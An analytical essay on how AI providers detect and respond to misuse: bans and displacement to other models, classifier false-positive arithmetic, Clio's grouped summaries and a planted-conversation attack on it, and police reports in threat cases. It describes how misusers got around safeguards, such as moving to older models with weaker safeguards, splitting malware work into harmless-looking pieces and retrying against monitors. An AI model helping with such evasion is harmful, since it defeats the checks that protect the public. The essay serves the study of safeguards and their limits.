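OpenAI only found out that the campaign had continued because the user came back for help polishing the report. If the user had used another tool for that, OpenAI's records would have shown a refusal and then no further requests, just as they would if the refusal had deterred the user.

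The third case involves distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI company Zhipu of doing this covertly and on a large scale. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. This is the clearest example of safeguards causing displacement, because Anthropic could see why the employees switched.

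Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation. The general pattern has some outside support. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them.

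The last case is a Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News." OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, and in 2025 banned a new set of accounts that were trying to continue it. The operators were making far fewer images with ChatGPT and instead had it write scripts for short videos, along with instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A French government agency also observed that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The exposure seems to have changed how the operators worked without persuading them to stop, but their main account on X had only 172 followers by August 2025.

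None of these four groups gave up entirely, but the reports are unlikely to cover people who did, because a person who quits after a ban gives the company nothing further to write about. The groups in the reports also tend to have staff, budgets and clients. OpenAI says that large scam centers very often respond to a ban by trying to restart. A bored teenager who loses an account after asking for malware may well find something else to do.

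A refusal can also make misuse less harmful without ending it. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic asked Claude to write material naming real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operative attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but that material named no one the security forces could arrest.

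### Using several providers at once

Misusers are often already using another provider's model when they are banned. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the people it caught were increasingly using several models. In one later fraud, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people on them. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model produced images. A ban by one provider would interrupt such a business, but the operators would already know how to use the other models.

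Two cases show the same people using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation with links to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before. In 2026, after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its platform, Anthropic found someone mass-producing Kenyan political posts.

Neither case establishes displacement from OpenAI to Anthropic, because the order in which companies discover people may not be the order in which those people started using their models. Suppose someone opens accounts with both providers in January, OpenAI closes one in March, and Anthropic finds the other in June. The ban displaced misuse only if the person used Claude more after March than they would have without it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the dates needed to check this.

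### How far behind are open-weight models?

A banned user who moves to a competitor may eventually be banned again, because the competitor is probably monitoring too. Open-weight models remove that risk, so displacement depends heavily on how good they are.

Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026 (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI found a larger overall gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

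If these estimates are right, a hacker who leaves the most capable monitored model for an open-weight one will be using a model roughly half a year behind. Open-weight models should reach the same level after about that long, but the delay can still be valuable if software makers use it to find and fix the flaws that hackers could exploit with the newer model.

The gap matters less for tasks that open-weight models already do well enough, which may now include much of the preparatory work in the 832-account study. The 6.5 percent who used Claude to move through live networks would probably have lost more by switching, although some attackers already combine freely available models with ready-made attack software.

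The gap also applies only if the misuser could have used the best closed model freely. If that model's safeguards would have blocked the work, the open-weight model should be compared with whichever closed model would have helped, and that gap is smaller and could be zero.

There is evidence that some misusers choose open-weight models. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi described a much larger program, with hundreds of staff, that ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. A consultant to Mali's intelligence service used Claude, a monitored model, for the difficult engineering involved in designing a national surveillance system, but used unmonitored local models for the routine work of the finished system.

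Other misusers kept using services that providers monitor. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write short posts and draw political cartoons. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so they had to get around its restrictions. Under Musser's switching condition, people who write short posts should leave as soon as an open-weight model can write them about as well. These groups had not left, and OpenAI does not know why.

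The two groups that kept using ChatGPT may have wanted better images or more natural English, or individual employees may have used the tool they knew. If a ban causes almost no inconvenience, it also gives people little reason to leave. These two cases cannot show that most groups stay, because OpenAI can catch only those still using ChatGPT and would miss any that had switched, however many there were.

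### Why bans do not reveal a deterrence rate

To calculate how much monitoring deters misuse, a provider would need to know how much misuse there would have been without monitoring. It cannot work this out from ban counts, because they depend on how much misuse it detects as well as how much occurs. The table shows three hypothetical ways for bans to rise from 100 to 150.

| | Misusers | Share caught | Bans |
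|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if misuse grows | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |
| Second year, if detection improves | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| Second year, if detection improves and deters some people | 750 | 20% | 150 |

In the last row, misuse fell by a quarter while bans rose by half. A company that published only its bans would appear to have a growing misuse problem. The people it deterred may never have opened an account, so they may not appear in its records.

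Counting accounts instead of people adds another error. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, while a single account that Anthropic investigated for virus research belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some hackers used access credentials stolen from legitimate customers, so the misuse appeared under the victims' names.

The choice of cases also distorts the picture. Anthropic picked its cases for novelty. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, which cannot be close to a full count of misuse on a service as large as ChatGPT. Persistent groups make better case studies than people who quit, which makes returning after a ban look more common than it is. But providers also miss some people who return, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error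 is larger.

### Why the newest models are missing from the cases

Almost all of Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or the even more capable Mythos models. This suggests that the stronger safeguards on the newest models work.

Zhipu's retreat from Fable supports it, as does the case of a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on dangerous bird flu viruses. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger models, and all of the researcher's exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been.

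However, the safeguards may not explain the whole pattern. The general public cannot use Mythos, so few misusers had the chance. Fable launched partway through the period, and investigations take time. If the newest models handled 5 percent of all use and misuse were equally common on every model, a random set of 36 cases would include none from the newest models about 16 percent of the time. Anthropic did not choose its cases at random, but the calculation shows that the absence of such cases can be less surprising than it sounds.

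Price could also steer people toward older models, though not people who use stolen credentials, since they pay nothing. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of Fable. Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when an Iranian malware developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces, and someone may have done the same with a newer model.

The cases are good evidence that the safeguards pushed some people onto weaker models, but they show less clearly that the safeguards are why so few cases involved the strongest models. To find out, Anthropic could publish the rate of confirmed misuse per million conversations for each model, using the same detection methods over the same months. It could also report what people did after Fable refused their requests.

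Even if the safeguards explain everything, part of their effect was to displace misuse from one Anthropic model to another. The bird flu researcher kept working with Sonnet 4, which was about a year old. If open-weight models were then only a few months behind the best closed ones, some were probably more capable overall than Sonnet 4. The researcher stayed with Claude anyway, which is another reason to doubt that misusers always find the best alternative.

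### What monitoring can do without deterring anyone

A ban can be useful even if the banned person plans to return. It interrupts the misuse, and the provider may have learned enough to help others stop it.

Interrupting an operation is most useful while it is still being built. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles had attracted little attention, and Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an audience, though the network might never have built one. OpenAI traced six posts that a Russian operator had generated in a single batch. One received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Follower counts probably mattered more than the writing, and new websites have few followers.

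A ban comes too late when the user already has what they need. Closing the Malian consultant's account stopped further engineering work but did not affect the surveillance system already running. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write rocket guidance software and, within hours of an apparently failed test, asked it what had gone wrong. The bans ended the group's access to Claude, but the group had already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

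The case for sharing information is stronger, because the benefit does not depend on what the offender does next. When criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used Claude to steal data from companies, Anthropic contacted victims and the authorities. A company that learns which passwords the thieves took can change them, making the old ones useless whichever AI model the thieves use.

Tips also help companies find people they would otherwise miss. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and one from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian operation that was planting articles on African news sites. Researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, alerted Anthropic to the operative in the Central African Republic. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating fraud with other AI companies and with Apple and Google. The fraud depended on several models, two app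 stores and a payment system, and any of the companies that provide them can make such a fraud harder to run.

AI providers can make it harder for banned users to move to another provider by sharing tips about them, as long as the receiving company checks each tip instead of banning people on another company's word. Sharing tips cannot stop banned users from switching to a model they run at home.

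Providers also use what they learn to improve their safeguards. After investigating weapons projects, Anthropic introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These protect against people it has never investigated, including some too careful to get caught. Outsiders cannot easily measure the improvement because Anthropic does not publish miss rates for the old and new classifiers on the same test cases.

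This kind of intelligence is less useful when requests are ambiguous. OpenAI found that hackers and propagandists often used its models to translate text, fix code or build websites, which millions of other people also do. In 2025, it also found no evidence that its models had given the hackers abilities they could not have obtained elsewhere. If the models gave them none, the bans made the hackers' work slower and less convenient but did not take away anything essential. Bans should matter more when models do more of the attack, which happened in many of Anthropic's 2026 cases.

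### Data that would measure displacement

A good first step would be to measure how many banned users return. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people and recognizes 300 of them on new accounts within three months. To estimate how many it missed, the provider could hire testers, ban them, have them try to return, and count how many it recognizes. If it recognizes 60 percent of the testers, the true number of banned users who returned is probably closer to 500. That estimate would be too low if real offenders hide better than the testers.

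The other 500 either stopped or went elsewhere, and the provider cannot tell which from its own records. Several providers could match their banned users, ideally through a trusted third party, and check whether each user joined a competitor before or after the ban. If they found 200 of the 500 at a competitor, but 120 had been there before the ban, only 80 would be new arrivals. Some of those 80 would have tried the competitor anyway, so the providers should also check how many misusers who haven't been banned start using a second model in a typical three months.

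Matched lists could also help estimate how many misusers all the providers have missed, using a method that biologists developed for counting animals. If one provider independently finds 200 misusers, another finds 150, and 30 are on both lists, the second provider found 15 percent of the first one's misusers. If it finds the same share of all misusers, there are about 1,000 in total. The method assumes that everyone on the list uses both providers and that one provider's discovery does not lead to the other's. Tips like the one about Kenya break the second assumption. They increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so the companies would have to compare lists before sharing any names.

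To distinguish an increase in misuse from an improvement in detection, a provider could keep running its old classifier alongside the new one and report both counts each month. If the old classifier's count also rises, better detection is probably not the whole explanation. A falling count would be harder to interpret, because people learn to evade a classifier over time. The provider would have to run both classifiers as the conversations happen, since it deletes many of them within weeks.

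Experiments would be more convincing than records of banned accounts. For minor violations, a provider could randomly give some users a warning and others a temporary suspension, then compare how many in each group break the rules again. It could not responsibly do the same with people planning attacks, so the results would apply mainly to careless and curious users, about whom the published cases provide the least information.

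No provider can count what people do with an open-weight model on a private computer. Police could record which models they find on the devices they seize, and researchers could ask convicted fraudsters what they did after a ban. Victims' reports of fraud would be the closest equivalent to crash records, because they exist whether or not anyone monitored the offender. But victims seldom know whether a model wrote the message, let alone which one.

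## How accurately misuse can be detected, and how much must be read

When misuse is rare, even a very good classifier will flag far more innocent conversations than harmful ones. A person or another program then has to read the flagged conversations to find the harmful ones.

### One million conversations

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are misuse, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8.7 percent of its flags would be right.

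The general formula is

**share of flags that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)**

where b is the base rate, r is the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. For half of the flags to be right in this example, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, which is roughly the base rate itself. Catching all 100 harmful conversations instead of 95 would hardly change the result.

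The next table keeps the same classifier and changes only the base rate.

| Misuse per million conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows the true base rates, but spam is surely more common than attempts to build a biological weapon. A provider might reasonably use this classifier to block suspected spam automatically. If the provider looked for weapons projects with the same accuracy, it would have to read about a hundred innocent people's conversations for each real case.

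### A second stage of checking

Most providers have a slower, more accurate model check the flags first, so that people read fewer conversations. Suppose this second model confirms 95 percent of the correct flags and dismisses 90 percent of the false ones.

| Who reads | Conversations read | Misuse | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 |
| Second model | 1,095 | 95 | 1,000 |
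| Human reviewers | 190 | 90 | 100 |

Nearly half of the conversations that reach the reviewers now involve misuse, and an innocent conversation's chance of reaching them falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But the system misses ten harmful conversations instead of five.

The 90 percent figure is optimistic if both models make the same mistakes. If a novelist's murder scene is realistic enough for the first model to flag it, the second may well flag it too. If the second model dismissed only half of the false flags, people would read 590 conversations, 500 of them innocent. Reviewers may also need to read users' earlier conversations. If they opened 20 for each of the 190 flags left at the 90 percent rate, they would read another 3,800, more than half from innocent users.

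*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a second stage in a related field, detecting intruders on computer networks. As the second stage, Google's Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without dismissing any real attack that the first stage had found. A smaller model reduced them only to 6.7 a day and dismissed one real attack. In other arrangements, the second stage reduced false alarms partly by dismissing real attacks, and the share of attacks detected fell from 53 percent to between 30 and 41 percent. Gemini did better when the first stage gave it more of the evidence about each attack. But even the recommended arrangement caught only 67 percent of attacks, because a second stage can't recover attacks that the first one missed.

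### Published error rates

The most detailed figures on detecting AI misuse come from classifiers designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Nerdschalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* reports on a monitor that OpenAI introduced in 2025 for biological and chemical threats.

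| System | Result | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | Refused 0.38% of requests | Real traffic |
| Anthropic, first version | Wrongly flagged 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of very hard ones | Exam questions |
| Anthropic, successor | Flagged 0.05% of requests | Real traffic, December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Blocked 98.7% of dangerous requests | Hired testers' conversations |

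The 0.05 percent figure means 500 flags per million requests. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged requests were innocent, so the figure is not a false positive rate. But even if all of them were, this classifier would wrongly flag only about half as many requests as the hypothetical one above. It covers only one kind of misuse, though, and a provider that ran ten such classifiers, each for a different kind, could get up to 5,000 flags per million requests.

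The improvement from 0.38 to 0.05 percent was also probably smaller than it looks. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The final system had clearer advantages in that it needed less computation and was harder to get around.

A low average rate of wrongful blocks can hide a much higher rate for a few users. Most users never ask a very hard chemistry question, but the first version of the classifier would have wrongly blocked about a quarter of the hard exam questions. A research chemist could therefore be blocked often while most customers never noticed the classifier. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at interpreting the chemistry.

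Providers can check false positives on real traffic by reviewing the conversations they flagged. They can't measure misses this way, because a missed conversation looks like any other. Instead, they rely on testers who pretend to be misusers. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat Anthropic's newer system and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't measure the share of real misuse that gets through.

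A persistent user is more likely to get through than the blocking rate for a single attempt suggests. If OpenAI's monitor had a 98.7 percent chance of blocking each attempt, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 12 percent chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the person, if it keeps a record of each one.

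*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about test results. It describes Google's detectors for requests that would help with hacking. Detectors trained on short inputs did not work reliably on long ones, which are common in real use, so a provider that tested them only on short prompts would have overestimated how well they worked.

### The falling cost of reading everything

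Software can now check all traffic with very little extra computation. The first stage of Anthropic's newer system is a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

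The probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5 percent to a separate classifier. The whole system used 3.5 percent as much computing as the older design. The first version added 23 percent to the cost of running the model, so a system that used 3.5 percent as much would add less than 1 percent.

Providers therefore no longer have much financial reason to check only a sample of conversations. Human review is still expensive. At five minutes each, the 1,095 flags in the earlier example would take about 91 hours to read, and the 190 left after the second stage would take about 16.

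### What successful appeals suggest

Appeals provide some evidence about mistakes providers make when closing accounts. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and Anthropic's January and July 2026 updates. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from an article on the developer site DEV, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
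|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Appeals stayed close to 3.5 for every 100 bans, but their success rate roughly tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic may have made proportionally more mistakes when it banned nearly eight times as many accounts. It may instead have become more lenient on appeal, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as using Claude from an unsupported region. Readers could distinguish these explanations only if Anthropic broke down overturned bans by the reason for the ban.

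### Why some misuse takes weeks to recognize

Every figure so far, except those on appeals, concerns a single exchange or conversation, but some misuse becomes visible only over time. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used AI models to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

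A longer history helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is a fraudster, and that fraudsters are twice as likely as other people to ask a certain kind of question, such as how long a bank takes to reverse a transfer. One such question raises the odds of fraud to about 2 in 10,000, which would not justify reading anyone's account. If each further question doubles the odds again, ten questions in total raise them to about 1 to 10, and fourteen make fraud more likely than not.

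If the questions come three days apart, the fourteenth arrives on the fortieth day. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days never has more than ten or eleven of them at once, which is too few to make fraud the more likely explanation.

The doubling assumes that each question is independent evidence, which often isn't true. A bank's fraud investigator might ask all fourteen questions for work. A longer history can therefore make an innocent specialist look as suspicious as a guilty amateur, unless the rest of the history reveals the specialist's job.

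Brown and colleagues measured how much a user's history helps in detecting misuse. They split harmful biology questions into innocent-looking parts and mixed in similar parts of permitted questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an existing detector scored 0.60 when it judged one request at a time. A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it could see the most suspicious requests from the same user's history. All detectors did worse when the user also sent many harmless requests. The permitted questions also came from sensitive subjects, so the scores may understate how well the detectors would do on ordinary traffic.

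The larger model did not need the whole history. The simulated users sent up to 400 requests, and the system kept at most the 30 that looked worst. A provider could do the same and delete the rest, which would expose much less of an ordinary person's life. But it could not recheck the deleted requests after learning about a new kind of fraud, and it would have only the user's most suspicious requests, without the context that might clear them.

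A provider can detect some signs of misuse without storing text. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), an early proposal for monitoring AI services, lists the records a provider could use. They range from the time and size of each request, some of which the provider may already keep for billing, to the submitted images or text. Javadi and colleagues stressed that usage patterns often only suggest misuse. A very high rate of requests to a face recognition service, for example, might indicate mass surveillance or a busy photo company, and the provider usually has to look at the content to find out which.

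Providers also store conversations to train better classifiers. Plushcap (2025), summarizing an Anthropic announcement, reports that if consumers opt in, Anthropic keeps their data for five years, partly to improve new models and the classifiers that detect harmful use. Training a classifier requires examples of misuse but not the user's identity, so a provider could detach conversations from accounts first. It can't do that when it needs the conversation history to judge a particular account.

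### How Clio summarizes conversations in groups

If software can describe what large numbers of people are doing, perhaps nobody needs to read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built on this idea. It works in four main steps:

1. A Claude model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
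3. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A Claude model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes any description that contains private information.

An analyst might then see a group called "write cover letters" with the number of conversations in it, but not the letters.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94 percent of them into the correct category out of 20, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it got 84 percent right. The test itself may explain some of that gap, because Claude tended to avoid writing harmful examples and several categories overlapped.

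To test privacy, the researchers tracked 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10 percent of the conversations, about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions contained private information, meaning details that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. A Claude model made these judgments. It was right 98 percent of the time on a separate test, but it could miss the same kinds of private information as the Claude models that wrote the summaries.

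Clio is also cheap. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### When Clio looks for misuse

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts were used to ask for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them.

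However, this version of Clio lacked some of the privacy protections that Tamkin and colleagues had tested. When Anthropic ran Clio for safety purposes, it turned off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff could trace results back to individual accounts. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises automatic anonymization when it uses Clio for research or to study how people use its products. The privacy results above support that promise but don't apply to the safety version.

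Anthropic had a practical reason to remove the protections. If Clio hid every group with fewer than 50 accounts, it would hide the fake Bangladeshi news operation described earlier, in which one person used 29 accounts. A minimum low enough to reveal that operation would also reveal many small groups of innocent people.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it cannot reliably find one person acting alone. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be useful for identifying a single case of extreme misuse. When it finds a suspicious group of conversations, investigators still have to read some of them to decide who has broken a rule. Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based only on Clio's groups, since some of the users in them might be innocent.

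Group analysis can still reduce unnecessary reading by showing where a classifier goes wrong. In a sample of 500,000 real conversations, Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged résumés, harmless programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also missed some conversations, flagging only 31 percent of one group of unrestricted role-play. Another Claude model judged harm in this comparison, and its judgments agreed fairly closely with those of human reviewers. Correcting a mistake such as flagging résumés could spare thousands of people a false flag without anyone reading their conversations.

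### Testing Clio's successors

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic passed group-level evidence of misuse to its safety team.

The trial also showed that privacy can make errors harder to find. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing is wrong. Claude's group descriptions also sometimes assume the worst. A company that measured misuse by these descriptions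 could easily overestimate it.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines by planting conversations that made it reveal private details. The targets were artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public collection. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, the attackers could recover the person's illness in up to 65 percent of cases, and they were almost never wrong when the attack appeared to succeed. Automated privacy checks missed major leaks. The attack worked less often when Clio processed more conversations.

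Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out this kind of attack. Anthropic had judged, in the appendix they were criticizing, that planting conversations was possible but extremely difficult, because each study uses a random sample and the company reveals the dates only afterward. Sampling is a strong defense. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and an attacker would have to plant about 400 conversations for each one that got in. But a system that looks for misuse in all traffic cannot rely on sampling, and its main protection is that few people can see the results.

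*Urania* (2025) protects privacy more formally, with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The system adds a measured amount of randomness so that its results would be almost the same whether or not any particular conversation was in the data. An attacker can then learn very little about any one person, however clever the attack. The guarantee also prevents the provider from using the results to find a lone misuser, because a result that clearly exposed one person would break it.

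### Processing in sealed hardware

A provider can also prevent its own staff from reading conversations by processing them in a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the running program's memory so that the company operating the machine cannot read it. It also issues a signed statement of which program is running, which the user's device checks before sending anything. Users then have to trust the chip and whoever inspected the program, but not the provider's rules about staff access.

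The provider's view of conversations depends on what the program releases. If the program answers the user and then erases everything, the provider cannot review a conversation, search old ones for a new kind of fraud or give them to the police. The provider can still see which account is active, when, and roughly how much text is sent and received. A classifier could run inside the sealed environment and block dangerous answers without revealing them. The program could also keep an encrypted history for each account, so sealed hardware does not necessarily rule out detecting misuse over time.

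In the first example, the classifier would flag 1,095 conversations, and the provider wouldn't know which 95 were misuse. If it banned everyone flagged, it would punish more than ten innocent people for each misuser. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing avoids part of this problem because the business customer can read the full alert, but an individual consumer has no employer to do that.

The program could instead release only the conversations that both stages had flagged. Reviewers would then read 190 conversations out of a million, and the hardware would keep the rest out of their reach. Outsiders would have to inspect the classifiers to confirm this, but misusers could study the same code to learn what the classifiers miss. If the provider kept the code secret, users could not be sure that the classifiers flagged only misuse. A published limit on the number of conversations released would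 restrict how much the provider could read, but a surge in misuse could exceed the limit.

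## Cases in which AI companies reported users to the police, or did not

Once a reviewer has read a threat that software flagged, the provider can close the account, tell the police, do both or do nothing. It can err by sending the police to someone who was never going to hurt anyone, or by staying silent about someone who then hurts people. Several cases that became public in 2026 illustrate the choice, although it is often unclear what the user would have done.

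### The Florida "diary"

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun and that this was the "last chance." *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes these details to the arrest report. According to that report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them because they were so severe, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident.

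Anthropic has not confirmed this account of how it handled the messages, as Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) points out. The claim that she used AI like a "diary" comes from the sheriff's description of what she told investigators.

The charge is better established. Court records list a felony charge, filed on September 30 under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for November 2. The press had apparently reported no plea or verdict by early December.

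If the arrest report is accurate, Anthropic's decision to report her seems reasonable even if she was only venting, because her messages named a target, mentioned a weapon and suggested that she might act at once. A verdict would not settle whether Anthropic was right, because the charge concerns the threat and she could be guilty without having intended an attack. It would help more to know whether she had a new gun, which deputies could check but Anthropic's staff could not.

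### A threat against Anthropic's chief executive

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a user in San Francisco. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes a police report obtained by the local news site The San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned the account and told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. As of September 4, the police had not arrested or charged him.

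Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* places the call to the police in the previous year. Brinsa's timeline is more detailed and probably right.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked as intended, but more than three and a half days passed between the messages and the call. That is a long time if Anthropic thought the man might be about to kill someone. It is unclear how much of the delay came before a person read the messages and how much came while staff decided what to do.

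According to Boguslaw in The American Prospect, Anthropic also refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. This gave the man some privacy, but it left the police with only a paraphrase from the company he had threatened. Anthropic told them that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic." He had reportedly written that he had Amodei "in his sights," which is alarming but narrower. A few exact quotations might have been fairer to him and more useful to the police.

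Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime" policing and connects it to Anthropic's monitoring of activists, but the two should be considered separately. In Boguslaw's example, Anthropic tracked a protest through an outside service called Samdesk, not by reading activists' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also had reason to take threats seriously. Days after the August messages, guards in its lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed.

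A company that may be the victim of a threat is poorly placed to judge how credible it is. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that its security staff track worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process." If the same staff helped decide whether to report a Claude user, their fear for colleagues could easily influence the decision.

A third case also involved a threat against Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reported in December 2026 that a man in South Korea had threatened the company's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. This time, Anthropic gave the messages and the man's data to the FBI. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. Anthropic may have changed its policy since August, or it may make exceptions.

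### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for misuse about eight months earlier but had not told the police. The Wall Street Journal first reported this and OpenAI confirmed it, according to Mother Jones (2026).

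A rule that requires an imminent threat could lead to this decision. Futurism quotes an OpenAI statement that reviewers could ban users who were planning to harm others, and might contact the police if the threat of serious physical harm was imminent. A real plan may not count as imminent if the attack is still months away.

After the ban, OpenAI also saw no more messages from that account, which might have shown the attack getting closer. OpenAI could hardly have let someone keep planning violence with ChatGPT just to monitor them, but a company that bans a user without telling the police can lose sight of warning signs when it cuts off the user's access to help from the AI.

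Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew about other worrying behavior by the attacker, so one more report might have changed nothing, or it might have led them to act. Police can look up earlier calls to a house and whether anyone there owns a gun, while an AI company usually has only the conversations.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized. The company's current policy still requires the risk to be imminent and credible, but the user need not have named a target, a weapon and a time. This should make it easier to report someone whose plans are vague, but it is less clear that it would make it easier to report someone with a detailed plan for an attack months away.

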